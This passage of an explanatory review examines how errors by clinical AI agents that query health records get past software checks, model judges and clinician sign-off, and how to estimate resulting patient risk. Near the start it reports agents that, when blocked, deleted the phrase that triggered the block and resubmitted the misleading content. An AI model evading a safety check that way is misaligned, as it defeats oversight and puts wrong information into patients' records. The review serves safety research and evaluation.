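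Most of the blocks were also unnecessary. With both layers on, the software blocked 595 actions, but only 191 of them (32%) would have put an error in the record. The agents still completed about as many tasks, because they could revise a blocked entry and resubmit it. But 24% of the runs with at least one justified block still ended with a high-severity error. In some of these, the agent deleted the phrase that had triggered the block and resubmitted the misleading part.

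The choice of agent mattered more than the safeguards. With only the basic checks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made a high-severity error in 7.3% of runs and GLM-5.3 in 27.1%. The fixed rules were right in only 4 of the 35 cases where they blocked Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the arithmetic above predicts for a better agent.

The agent made 55% of the serious errors when it declared the task finished, for example without asking about a conflict between two reports. Eminovic and colleagues suggest that a person should confirm before an agent closes a task, which seems a sensible use of limited staff time.

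### Missing information

LLM judges are much worse at noticing missing facts than wrong ones. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using the notes that AI scribes write from recorded consultations. They made 500 pairs of notes, each with one complete note and one that had a fact removed, added or altered. The judges also had the transcript.

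The score is the share of pairs in which the judge rated the flawed note lower, with ties counting as half, so guessing scores 0.5. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on missing ones. When they read one note at a time, as they would in a clinic, none flagged notes with a missing fact reliably more often than complete notes. Rewording the instructions or asking the judge eight times didn't produce a usable check.

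Fox and colleagues argue that a judge has no text to examine when a fact is missing, as it would with a false statement. They propose having a model first list the important facts in the transcript, then check the note for each one. The model then answers specific questions such as "Does the note mention the clindamycin allergy?" instead of "Is anything missing?" This method flagged 24.6% of notes with a missing fact and 2.7% of complete notes. A version that did all the work in one longer call flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Both did badly when the fact missing from one section appeared under another heading.

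That is real progress, but most omissions still got through. The researchers run their own judge in production, so they had some interest in finding a method that works, though they also reported unflattering results for ordinary judges, including their own. The eight designs also had to answer without reasoning first, and the one-call method worked only when it was allowed to reason before answering.

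Ghafouri's judges did much better with missing steps, catching 95% of the skipped laboratory checks. This is probably because those tasks implied which check to look for, so the judges already had the kind of specific question that Fox and colleagues had to create. Open-ended requests don't provide one. If an agent returns a list of patients due for a medication review, a judge asked whether anyone is missing has little information about whom to look for. Checking the list for some patients known to be due might help, but neither study tested this.

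### Choosing a judge

Medical training doesn't necessarily make a model a better judge. In Ghafouri's study, MedGemma 27B, a version of Gemma 3 27B with extra medical training, scored 0.73, while the general model scored 0.81. MedGemma also missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, which every other judge caught. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for letters to cancer patients at a German hospital. With the same instructions, MedGemma caught 13% of the clinical errors and a large Qwen3 model caught 90%. A version of that Qwen3 model with extended reasoning caught only 62%, although a larger share of its warnings were correct.

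Combining all six of Ghafouri's judges raised the score only from 0.81 to about 0.85, because they tended to miss the same errors.

The choice of judge can also change how safe an agent appears. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, tested instructions that told models to hold back when the evidence was incomplete. Unsafe overconfident answers fell by 24.7 percentage points when GPT-5.4-nano was the judge, and by 13.1 points when Claude Sonnet 5 was. Clinicians who did not know the judges' verdicts reviewed a sample of the answers. GPT-5.4-nano had flagged every answer they considered unsafe, but also 45% of those they considered safe. Such a judge could work as a first screen before human review, but its counts shouldn't appear in a safety report as error rates.

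Some judges agree closely with doctors on a narrow task. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* describes one that assessed answers to patients' questions about surgery and agreed with physician reviewers 93.1% of the time on 1,285 exchanges at two Mayo Clinic sites. *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026) reports that, for questions about health records, a GPT-4o-mini judge matched the majority of three physicians on 96.2% of 79 answers, though agreement was lower for omissions (83%) and invented information (73%). Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* and found that agreement with experts was often moderate to strong but varied a good deal between tasks. A hospital therefore has to compare a judge with its own clinicians on the work the agent will do, rather than rely on results from elsewhere.

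### When the tools fail

An agent can reason correctly and still fail because the record system returns a bad response. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of such failures and a software layer that tries to recover from them. The layer, MedGuard, sits between the agent and the record system and handles six types of failure.

| Tool failure | What MedGuard does |
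|---|---|
| The server rejects a search term because its interface has changed | Looks up the current term and corrects the request |
| A search fails with a temporary error | Tries again a limited number of times |
| The results are old or incomplete | Fetches them again from the main record and reads every page |
| The results include another patient's data | Checks who each result belongs to and fetches the right ones |
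| Two sources disagree | Checks the main record for results marked as final |
| A write times out, and it may or may not have worked | Compares the record before and after, then decides whether to resend |

The main test ran nine set-ups of small open models, with at most 14 billion parameters, on tasks adapted from MedAgentBench. When the researchers introduced a tool failure, each set-up failed 32% to 68% of the time on tasks it could otherwise complete. MedGuard raised the success rate on those tasks by 14 to 47 percentage points. In follow-up tests, it also did better than written recovery instructions for three of four models.

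Timeouts are especially hard to handle when an agent is placing an order. If an agent orders potassium and the request times out, it sees the same error message whether or not the order went through. Retrying could create a second order, but doing nothing could leave the patient without treatment. When the order had gone through and the software simply retried, one Qwen3 set-up created duplicates in 51 of 60 cases. With MedGuard, each of the nine set-ups created no duplicates in 60 cases.

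MedGuard, a recovery layer, increased the number of unsafe records with some models. Zhan and colleagues count a record as unsafe when it contains a forbidden change, such as an order for the wrong patient or with the wrong content. In 202 runs that required an action, MedGuard reduced the number of unsafe records from 67 to 5 for Gemma 3 12B but raised it from 125 to 174 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 22 to 71 for Phi-4-mini. This is likely because MedGuard helps the agent's requests get through, including the wrong ones. Llama 3.1 8B could complete only 13% of the tasks even when every tool worked, so MedGuard had little correct work to protect.

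The protection against duplicates also depends on new entries being visible immediately. When the researchers hid a completed order from MedGuard's next search, all four models tested failed in all 60 cases. MedGuard's rule is to resend an order if it finds no new entry, which is wrong when the entry exists but hasn't appeared yet. The protection also depends on nobody else adding the same order at that moment. When another program did so, the best model succeeded in only half of 120 cases. Hospital records have many users, so a hospital would have to test both situations on its own system.

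MedGuard's own error messages caused a further problem. In one group of tasks, it replaced the server's detailed errors with a general notice that verification had failed. Without the details it needed to correct its requests, Qwen3.5-9B kept sending invalid ones, and its successes fell from 481 to 297 out of 732. Its unsafe records fell from 12 to none over the same tasks, so a hospital that tracked only unsafe records would have concluded that the agent had improved.

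## Which errors will a clinician catch?

Errors that get past the software reach a clinician, whose approval is often the last check before an answer affects a patient. The usual reassurance about AI scribes, according to Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) in *One note in three*, is that a clinician signs every note. They audited 565 notes that three commercial scribes had drafted from 142 consultations. Leaving aside invented names and dates, about a quarter of the drafts contained an error that two AI models had tried and failed to explain away. Clinicians therefore have many errors to catch before they sign. Researchers have measured how well clinicians catch errors by planting some in AI output and counting how many they miss.

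### Experiments with planted errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors from a hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area to answer 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-written draft reply, four of which contained errors. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts on average, so a typical doctor sent two or three of the four without fixing the error. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one dealt with all four. Even so, 90% called the drafts trustworthy.

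Raj Ratwani, who directs a centre for human factors research at MedStar Health, gives a miss rate of 75% in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). He is probably referring to the same study, in which case two thirds is the better figure.

Training doctors in the weaknesses of AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors in the trial had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o, now an old model. Half the doctors got the suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. About 70%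 of participants consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

In the trial, doctors offered only unaltered AI suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and doctors offered some faulty ones scored 73.3%. This gap understates the effect of a wrong suggestion, because the second group's average includes three cases where the suggestions had no errors. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, the second group scored about 62% on the faulty ones (2 × 73.3 − 84.9 = 61.7). Every doctor was offered AI advice, so the trial can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none.

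Radiologists were even more likely to follow wrong suggestions in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

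| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although on average they trusted these less than the correct ones. It contrasts this result with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice and mostly trusted their own judgement. The dermatologists were specialists who could look at the skin images themselves, whereas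 a doctor who receives a count of 148 patients has nothing comparable to examine.

### Judging plausibility and comparing with the record

A clinician can read an agent's answer and judge whether it seems plausible, or check it against the patient's record. Both count as "review" in a hospital's procedures, but they catch different errors.

| Error | Judging whether the answer looks right | Opening the entry it came from | Searching the rest of the record |
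|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium of 41 instead of 4.1 | Catches it | Catches it | Not needed |
| Last month's potassium given as today's | Misses it | Catches it if the reviewer reads the date | Not needed |
| Another patient's normal potassium | Misses it | Catches it if the entry shows whose it is | Not needed |
| An allergy missing from a summary | Usually misses it | There is no entry to open | Catches it |
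| A false diagnosis in the record itself | Catches it only if the clinician knows the patient | Misses it | May catch it if the supporting tests are absent |

Clinicians can miss errors even when they have the source open. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians compare AI summaries with the consultation transcripts or hospital notes behind them. The clinicians highlighted important content missing from each summary and then edited the summary. In the 38 reviews without software assistance, they found 50.4% of the omissions and removed or rewrote 47% of the sentences that the source did not support. One clinician found 70% of the omissions and another found 20%.

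The three clinicians co-wrote the paper, and GPT-5 listed the omissions. Only about 15% of the passages the clinicians highlighted were on that list, so they evidently disagreed with the model about what a summary should contain. The 50.4% figure may therefore be too harsh. Taste matters less in judging whether the source supports a sentence, but the clinicians still left more than half of the unsupported sentences alone.

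Doctors at UC San Diego who reviewed AI summaries of real patient charts complained mostly about omissions. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected comments from ten doctors on 147 summaries by the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The doctors mentioned missing information 46 times and invented or wrong information five times. In one of the five, the summary listed a patient's aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) as moderate when a cardiology note listed it as severe. Kahl and colleagues point out that missing information is harder to detect than invented information. Their count includes only the omissions that a doctor noticed, so the true imbalance may be larger.

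### Clinicians who do better with AI

AI assistance often improves clinicians' work. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports a randomised study in which it significantly improved the plans that generalist doctors wrote for specialist-level cases. Many of the doctors missed much of this benefit because they used the AI too little, which was a bigger problem for them than relying on it too much.

The pattern holds outside medicine too. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which people with AI outperformed people alone in 85% of studies. On average, though, the combination did slightly worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, especially on decision tasks. One likely reason is that people sometimes overrule correct output. A reviewer can make the same mistake with an agent's output, for example by removing a patient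 who belongs on a list.

These results are compatible with the planted-error experiments. Inexperienced radiologists were 79.7% accurate when the AI's suggestions were right and 19.8% accurate when they were wrong. If 30% of suggestions were wrong, their average accuracy would be about 62% (0.7 × 79.7 + 0.3 × 19.8). If only 1% were wrong and the radiologists behaved the same way, it would be 79.1%, but they would still get four out of five of the affected mammograms wrong. A good AI system can therefore improve clinicians' average performance even if they are poor at spotting its mistakes, so a trial that reports only average performance provides little evidence about the value of their review.

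### Why careful people miss errors

Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into following wrong advice despite contrary information and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. A doctor using a record agent might make the first mistake by ordering potassium based on a misreported result. A practice makes the second when it doesn't call a patient because the agent left her off its list.

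*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI when its answers are harder to check. This is a problem for queries about groups of patients, where agents make more errors than on single patients and clinicians have the most to check. The article also reports that showing the AI's reasons doesn't reliably help and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations.

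A clinician's confidence is also a poor sign of whether the software is wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, participants diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the software suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested the wrong one. They felt somewhat more confident when using the software, though that difference could be due to chance, and their confidence did not vary with whether the software was right.

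Clinicians under time pressure are less likely to check carefully, and hospitals usually want the tool because it saves time. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a New York University study in which drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply. A doctor who spends five minutes checking one draft against the chart uses up the time saved on 15 replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study that drew on 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors, and says that correcting such drafts can take up doctors' time.

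Errors in a good agent's work are also rare. Suppose a doctor reviews 20 answers a day and one in a hundred is wrong. The doctor will see about one error in a five-day week and, if they catch half, will notice one every two weeks. After 99 correct answers, the doctor may not look closely at the hundredth. The experiments used much higher error rates: 22% of the message drafts, 30% of the later mammogram suggestions and half of the altered set of diagnostic cases. Doctors could well miss a larger share of errors in daily work, although they may also take more care when the patient is real.

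Clinicians have the same difficulty with omissions as the model judges did. A false statement about an allergy may contradict something the doctor remembers, but a summary that omits the allergy reads as smoothly as a complete one.

### The cost of checking every source

Kahl and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 million patient encounters in which doctors spent just over five minutes reviewing a chart. Clinicians in the study by Bedi and colleagues took 11.4 minutes to compare a summary with its source and edit it. The table applies these times to ordinary uses of an agent. Its figure of 20 seconds for opening a linked entry is an assumption.

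| Check | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Open two linked entries for each of 20 answers | 40 × 20 seconds | 13 minutes |
| Review the chart behind each of 20 answers | 20 × 5 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Compare 20 summaries with their sources and edit them | 20 × 11.4 minutes | 3 hours 48 minutes |
| Review the chart of every patient on a list of 148 | 148 × 5 minutes | 12 hours 20 minutes |
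| Review everyone the list left out | 9,740 × 5 minutes | 812 hours |

The last row uses the average size of the practices in the Nottinghamshire trial, about 9,900 patients. Nobody will check that many records, so a practice has to narrow its search for missing patients. For the semaglutide question, it could check only the patients who have a semaglutide prescription but no diabetes code.

Long records cause the same problem for a single patient. The clinicians in the *CARE* study needed about 8.4 seconds per sentence of source text. At that pace, the paper's longest set of hospital records, with about 360 sentences per patient, would take 50 minutes per patient. Records in FHIR-AgentBench averaged 9,000 entries, and a record of that length would take 21 hours at 8.4 seconds per entry.

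Checking a sample takes less work but gives weaker evidence that the list is correct. If 19 of the 148 patients didn't belong on the list, a reviewer who opened 20 charts at random would have about a one in twenty chance of seeing none of those 19.

A policy requiring clinicians to verify all outputs is realistic for a potassium result but not for a list of patients or a long summary. If a check takes eleven minutes and the hospital allows two, clinicians will only check whether the output looks plausible.

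### Making review more effective

Links to the source are the easiest improvement to make. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) tested software that opens the original note at the matching line when a user clicks a sentence in the summary. The 46 clinicians and trainees who tried it rated its usability 86 out of 100 on average, and several said it saved scrolling. But the researchers did not measure whether people caught more errors or worked faster.

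Some software finds the matching line in a record by similarity of meaning and labels a close match as verified. It might therefore match "moderate aortic stenosis" with "severe aortic stenosis". FHIR data allows a better method, because each entry has its own identifier and the software can record which entry a value came from. The link should open that entry and show the patient's name, the date, the unit and the status. Clinicians still can't use these links to find entries that the agent missed.

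Software can flag possible omissions in a summary, but the *CARE* study found no sign that flags led clinicians to correct more of them. Clinicians found 60.3% of the omissions when suspect passages were flagged and 50.4% when they were not, a difference that could be due to chance. The first figure rises to 79.0% if every flagged omission counts as caught, even when the clinician ignored the flag. Reviews took no longer with flags. When GPT-5 rated the edited summaries, editing had reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points with or without flags. Only about 18% of the flags marked a real omission, according to GPT-5's list.

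Showing the query in plain words helps mainly when the query is short and the clinician already knows its code sets.

For orders, software can require the clinician to confirm the patient, drug and dose. If a box displays the agent's values above an "Approve" button, the clinician can click without reading them. Software could instead have the clinician pick the patient and enter the dose before seeing the agent's proposal, then compare the two. That takes longer, so it makes most sense for high-risk drugs. Neither Bedi and colleagues nor Parambath and colleagues tested confirmations of this kind. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives some reason for caution, citing a trial in which cognitive forcing, a technique meant to interrupt hasty thinking, failed to reduce medical students' diagnostic errors. Confirming a dose is a much narrower task than making a diagnosis, so the result may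 not carry over.

Warnings about AI error may help a little. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which participants classified fictitious tissue samples with help from a biased AI, and concludes that warnings reduced the AI's influence on their decisions. But the doctors in the Pakistan trial still followed wrong advice after 20 hours of training, so a banner saying "AI can make mistakes" is unlikely to help much on its own.

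### Measuring reviewers with seeded errors

A hospital can test how well its own review works by seeding errors, or adding known mistakes to the outputs that staff review. Biro and colleagues did this in a simulation. In live use, the software would have to reveal and withdraw each seeded item as soon as the clinician made a decision about it, before anything reached the record or the patient.

The errors planted to test reviewers should resemble the agent's real ones, including omissions and plausible but wrong numbers. If every planted error is as obvious as a potassium of 41, reviewers will score well, but the hospital won't learn whether they catch the errors that matter. As with model judges, the test also has to measure how often reviewers reject correct work.

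Small tests give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If staff catch 10 of 20 seeded errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. If they catch 50 of 100, the range narrows to 40% to 60%. A single doctor will rarely see 100 seeded errors, so a hospital would have to pool results across staff. Pooling hides differences between clinicians, which can be as wide as the gap between 20% and 70% detection in the *CARE* study.

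*Complementary Vulnerabilities* adds that a second reader improves safety only if that reader doesn't fail on the same cases as the first for the same reasons. The agent that returned 771 patients instead of 250 had misread "first hospitalization" in a way that many doctors might. A reviewer who shares the misreading will approve the query however carefully they read it. Randomly seeded errors won't reveal this shared weakness, so the hospital would need to compare the real cases the agent gets wrong with those its reviewers get wrong.

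### The dispute over sign-off

Supporters of clinician sign-off argue that somebody with medical knowledge and authority has to decide what happens to a patient. Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, want agents to gather information and prepare work, and want a clinician to explicitly approve any high-impact action. They also call for audit trails, verification and monitoring after launch. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes a system that gives the approving clinician more information. It records the evidence available at each stage and the probability the agent gave each option, and it limits the agent to a fixed list of actions. The clinician can approve, change or reject a proposed order. The evaluation used past cases, so it doesn't show what clinicians would do with that record.

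Critics reply that sign-off assigns blame without reducing error. Ratwani says that people are generally bad at this kind of vigilance, and that a human in the loop is not always a safeguard. *First, do NOHARM* argues that reviewing every case is neither scalable nor mentally sustainable as AI systems produce more recommendations. Yet Kahl and colleagues write that a doctor who acts on a wrong summary would be liable. Ratwani says that record software suppliers' contracts typically leave liability with the hospital or practice, and that the same is happening with AI.

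The critics have the better evidence on error detection. In both studies where clinicians had to correct faulty AI text, they left at least half of the planted errors or unsupported sentences in place. But a doctor who approves an order may know that the patient has stopped taking a drug or doesn't want the treatment, facts an agent can't find if nobody wrote them down. That is a good reason to keep the approval step, but a hospital shouldn't assume the step removes most of the agent's errors unless it has measured this with its own staff.

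The American Medical Association has proposed sharing responsibility among the developer, the hospital and the clinician. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* links accountability to what each party can know and control, which is a workable way to divide that responsibility. A doctor who can open the potassium entry with one click can reasonably be held responsible for checking its date. The hospital team that maintains the code set can tell that it lacks a new strength of semaglutide, but the doctor can't tell this from a list of 148 names.

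## How does an error rate in testing become a risk to patients?

A wrong answer in a test harms nobody, and many wrong answers in a hospital do no damage either. For an agent's error to hurt a patient, it has to be serious enough to affect care, get past the software checks and the clinician, and then cause an injury when someone acts on it. Multiplying these chances gives a rough estimate of the risk:

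> harms per month = queries per month
> × chance of a consequential error
> × chance that the software checks miss it
> × chance that the clinician misses it
> × chance that it then causes harm

A consequential error is one that could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Test scores usually count trivial errors too, so someone has to separate the two kinds. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B, an older open-weight model, answered questions about patient records with 95.3% accuracy. An automated grader marked 78 of its 1,664 answers wrong. A cancer specialist then reread each of the 78 with the record open and judged whether it was correct after all, a clinically insignificant error, or a significant one.

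Only the significant errors belong in the chain. If they made up half of the 78, an overall error rate of 4.7% would mean a significant-error rate of 2.3%. This method may miss some errors, because the specialist saw few of the answers that the grader had passed.

### The same chain in ISO 14971

Makers of medical devices already reason this way. ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, including software. Its current edition, ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

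The standard distinguishes a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, from a hazardous situation, which is a circumstance that exposes a patient to that hazard. If a doctor prescribes a dose based on another patient's result, the wrong result is the hazard and prescribing from it is the hazardous situation. People often use "hazard" more loosely, for any situation that could lead to patient harm.

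*Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* explains that the probability of harm can be split in the same way. Van Vroonhoven, who wrote it, led the working group responsible for the standard.

> P = P1 × P2

P1 is the chance that a hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the chance that it then leads to harm. The standard doesn't require this split, but it suits agents well. P1 combines the chances that the agent makes an error, that the software fails to catch it, and that the clinician misses it too. A hospital can largely measure P1, but P2 depends on the patient. For example, a potassium supplement ordered by mistake may not harm a healthy 30-year-old, but it could stop the heart of someone with kidney failure.

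ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to set their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. Other organisations can use the standard's process for products that the law doesn't treat as medical devices.

*Guidance on the application of ISO 14971 to medical device software*, from BSI, the British standards body, recommends judging most software risks on severity alone, without estimating probability. The argument is reasonable, because software doesn't wear out and fail at random, and the probability of a fault is very hard to estimate.

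That makes sense for a conventional program, where a bug is either there or not. An agent's errors are easier to count because a tester can ask it thousands of questions and see how many answers are wrong. P2 is still mostly guesswork, though. The chain is useful for comparing designs and finding the weakest step, but a low final estimate is a poor reason to accept an error that could kill someone.

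### A worked example

The figures below are hypothetical. An agent handles 10,000 queries a month, and 2% of its answers contain a consequential error. Software catches 80% of those errors, and 5% of the errors that reach patients cause harm. The two columns differ only in how many of the errors that software misses are caught by clinicians.

| | Clinicians catch 50% | Clinicians catch 10% |
|---|---|---|
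| Queries | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Consequential errors | 200 | 200 |
| Left after software checks | 40 | 40 |
| Left after clinician review | 20 | 36 |
| Harms per month | 1 | 1.8 |

In ISO's terms, the first column has a P1 of 0.2% (20 in 10,000) and a P2 of 5%, so the chance of harm is one in 10,000 queries.

An 80% catch rate is below the 97% that a rule-based checker and a panel of model judges reached on Ghafouri's planted errors, but well above the one-third of serious errors that similar safeguards removed in the German radiology trial. A 50% catch rate is about what clinicians achieved when they corrected AI summaries with the source open. The 5% is an assumption. The last figure in the first column would be 0.2 harms a month if it were 1%, and 4 if it were 20%.

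The number of harms depends on the share of errors each safeguard misses, so the same ten-point gain in catch rate can prevent more harm in one safeguard than in another. Raising the software's catch rate from 80% to 90% halves the number of harms, because the share of errors it misses falls from 20% to 10%. Raising the clinicians' catch rate from 50% to 60% prevents only a fifth of the harms, because the share they miss falls from 50% to 40%.

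### Safeguards that miss the same errors

The second column is probably more accurate, even for a hospital whose clinicians catch half of all errors in a test, because the errors that reach clinicians have already passed the software's checks and tend to be the plausible ones.

Suppose 160 of the 200 errors are obvious, such as a potassium of 41 or an order with no matching patient, and the other 40 look plausible. The software catches every obvious error and none of the plausible ones. The clinicians are also good at catching the obvious errors.

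| | Errors | Caught by software | Caught by clinicians if they saw every error | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 160 | 160 | 96 (60%) | 0 |
| Plausible | 40 | 0 | 4 (10%) | 36 |
| All | 200 | 160 (80%) | 100 (50%) | 36 |

It is true that the software catches 80% of errors and that the clinicians catch 50%. Multiplying the two miss rates (0.2 × 0.5) predicts that 20 errors will get through, but 36 do. The multiplication is valid only if the clinician is as likely to miss an error that the software missed as any other error. The correct formula uses a conditional probability:

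> chance that both miss = chance that the software misses × chance that the clinician misses an error *the software has missed*

The two separate catch rates don't determine how many of the errors missed by the software the clinicians would catch. If they caught all of them, no errors would get through, and if they caught none, 40 would, so there could be anywhere from zero to two harms a month.

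Safeguards with different weaknesses can together miss fewer errors than you would expect from multiplying their individual miss rates. For example, a rule that compares patient identifiers and a doctor who knows the patient has stopped taking a drug are unlikely to miss the same errors.

Adding more language models is a less reliable way to get that benefit. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), groups of three models voted on multiple-choice radiology questions. Without reference material, all three chose the same wrong answer on 5.9% of questions on average. A typical model in the study was wrong on 26.5% of questions, so three such models with unrelated errors would all be wrong on about 1.9% (0.265³) and would choose the same wrong answer even less often. A clinician would also find a unanimous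 vote especially trustworthy.

Van Vroonhoven's advice on built-in safeguards offers a way to avoid the problem. He discourages estimating what the risk would be without a safeguard that is always part of the design. For an agent whose checks always run, this means testing clinicians on the errors that get past those checks. In the example, such a test would have given the 10% directly.

### What a test with no errors leaves open

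An agent that answers 300 test questions without an error could still have an error rate of up to about 1%. At a 1% rate, the chance of getting all 300 right is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a perfect score rules out higher rates with about 95% confidence. Over 10,000 uses, a 1% error rate would produce about 100 errors.

The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. If *n* trials produce no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*.

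| Trials without an error | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) | Errors in 10,000 uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

With the other assumptions from the second column of the worked example, 100 consequential errors a month would lead to 0.9 harms. A perfect score on 300 test questions can't rule out that rate of harm. A single error in the 300 would raise the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6%.

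Drug researchers face the same problem when a trial finds no side effects. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula that works for other confidence levels. For 300 clean trials, it puts the upper limit at about 1.5% with 99% confidence. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 30 of the 300 test questions involved insulin, the upper limit for insulin questions is about 10%, regardless of how the agent did on the other 270.

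The 300 tasks in MedAgentBench come from ten templates, so they may also amount to far fewer than 300 independent trials. If an agent tends to get either all or none of the tasks from one template right, a perfect score is closer to ten independent successes than to 300. Ten trials without an error would leave an upper limit of about 26% on the share of task types that the agent gets wrong.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting that none occurred. MedAgentBench's grader, for example, doesn't test for skipped laboratory checks, so an agent that regularly skipped them could finish the benchmark with no recorded errors.

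A pilot on real patients has the same statistical limit. At 10,000 queries a month, three months without any harm is compatible with a true rate of one harm a month. Harms also go unreported. Joyce, Economou and Silcox explain in *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026) that patients and families are often the first to notice harm but rarely know that an AI tool played a part in their care. If the true rate were 1.8 harms a month and staff recognised half of them, a three-month pilot would have about a 7% chance of recording none.

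Reviewing a random sample of answers has a similar weakness. *First, do NOHARM* argues that such reviews can't systematically detect rare but severe failures. If one answer in a month's 10,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who reads 200 of them has a 2% chance of seeing it. The paper's benchmark instead starts from the possible harms. Twenty-nine doctors helped produce 12,747 judgements of whether particular medical actions would benefit or harm the patient, so the benchmark can measure severity as well as frequency. Joyce and colleagues also recommend tracking near misses, which happen more often than harms and can reveal a weakness before it injures anyone.

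### How severe is the harm?

The chain counts a day of nausea and a death as one harm each, so it needs a severity scale. A common scale for medication errors comes from the US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP). NCC MERP (2022) encourages its use in all health care settings. The table illustrates the scale's nine categories with an agent that reports a patient's potassium as lower than it is.

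| Category | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances that could cause an error | The agent's display leaves out the dates of results |
| B | An error that doesn't reach the patient | A pharmacist stops the potassium order |
| C | An error that reaches the patient without harm | The patient takes one unnecessary tablet |
| D | Monitoring needed to confirm there was no harm, or action needed to prevent it | The patient needs another blood test |
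| E | Temporary harm that needs treatment | The patient becomes weak and needs treatment |
| F | Temporary harm that leads to or prolongs a hospital stay | The hospital admits the patient |
| G | Permanent harm | The patient has lasting brain damage |
| H | Treatment needed to sustain life | Staff resuscitate the patient |
| I | Death | The patient's heart stops and staff cannot restart it |

Only categories E to I count as harm. NCC MERP specifies that an error of omission reaches the patient. If an agent leaves a patient off a medication review list, the error therefore belongs in category C or higher, even if the patient is not harmed.

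The scale classifies what happened, so the same potassium error can fall anywhere from B to I, depending on whether the pharmacist catches it and how well the patient's kidneys work. This works for incident reports, but before launch there are no outcomes to classify, so a hospital has to identify the worst plausible outcome and estimate how likely each milder one is. Van Vroonhoven warns against looking only at the worst case, because a less severe harm can happen so much more often that it poses the greater risk.

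A case from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives some idea of P2, although it involved no AI agent. VA OIG's *New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events of Patient Harm* (2022), a report by the department's inspector general, describes a new record system at a hospital in Washington State. Between October 2020 and June 2021, the system failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders for tests, appointments and other care. The orders looked complete to the clinicians who placed them. One order was for psychiatric follow-up for a homeless patient at risk of suicide. Nobody scheduled the appointment, and he later called a crisis line with a razor in his hand and went into hospital.

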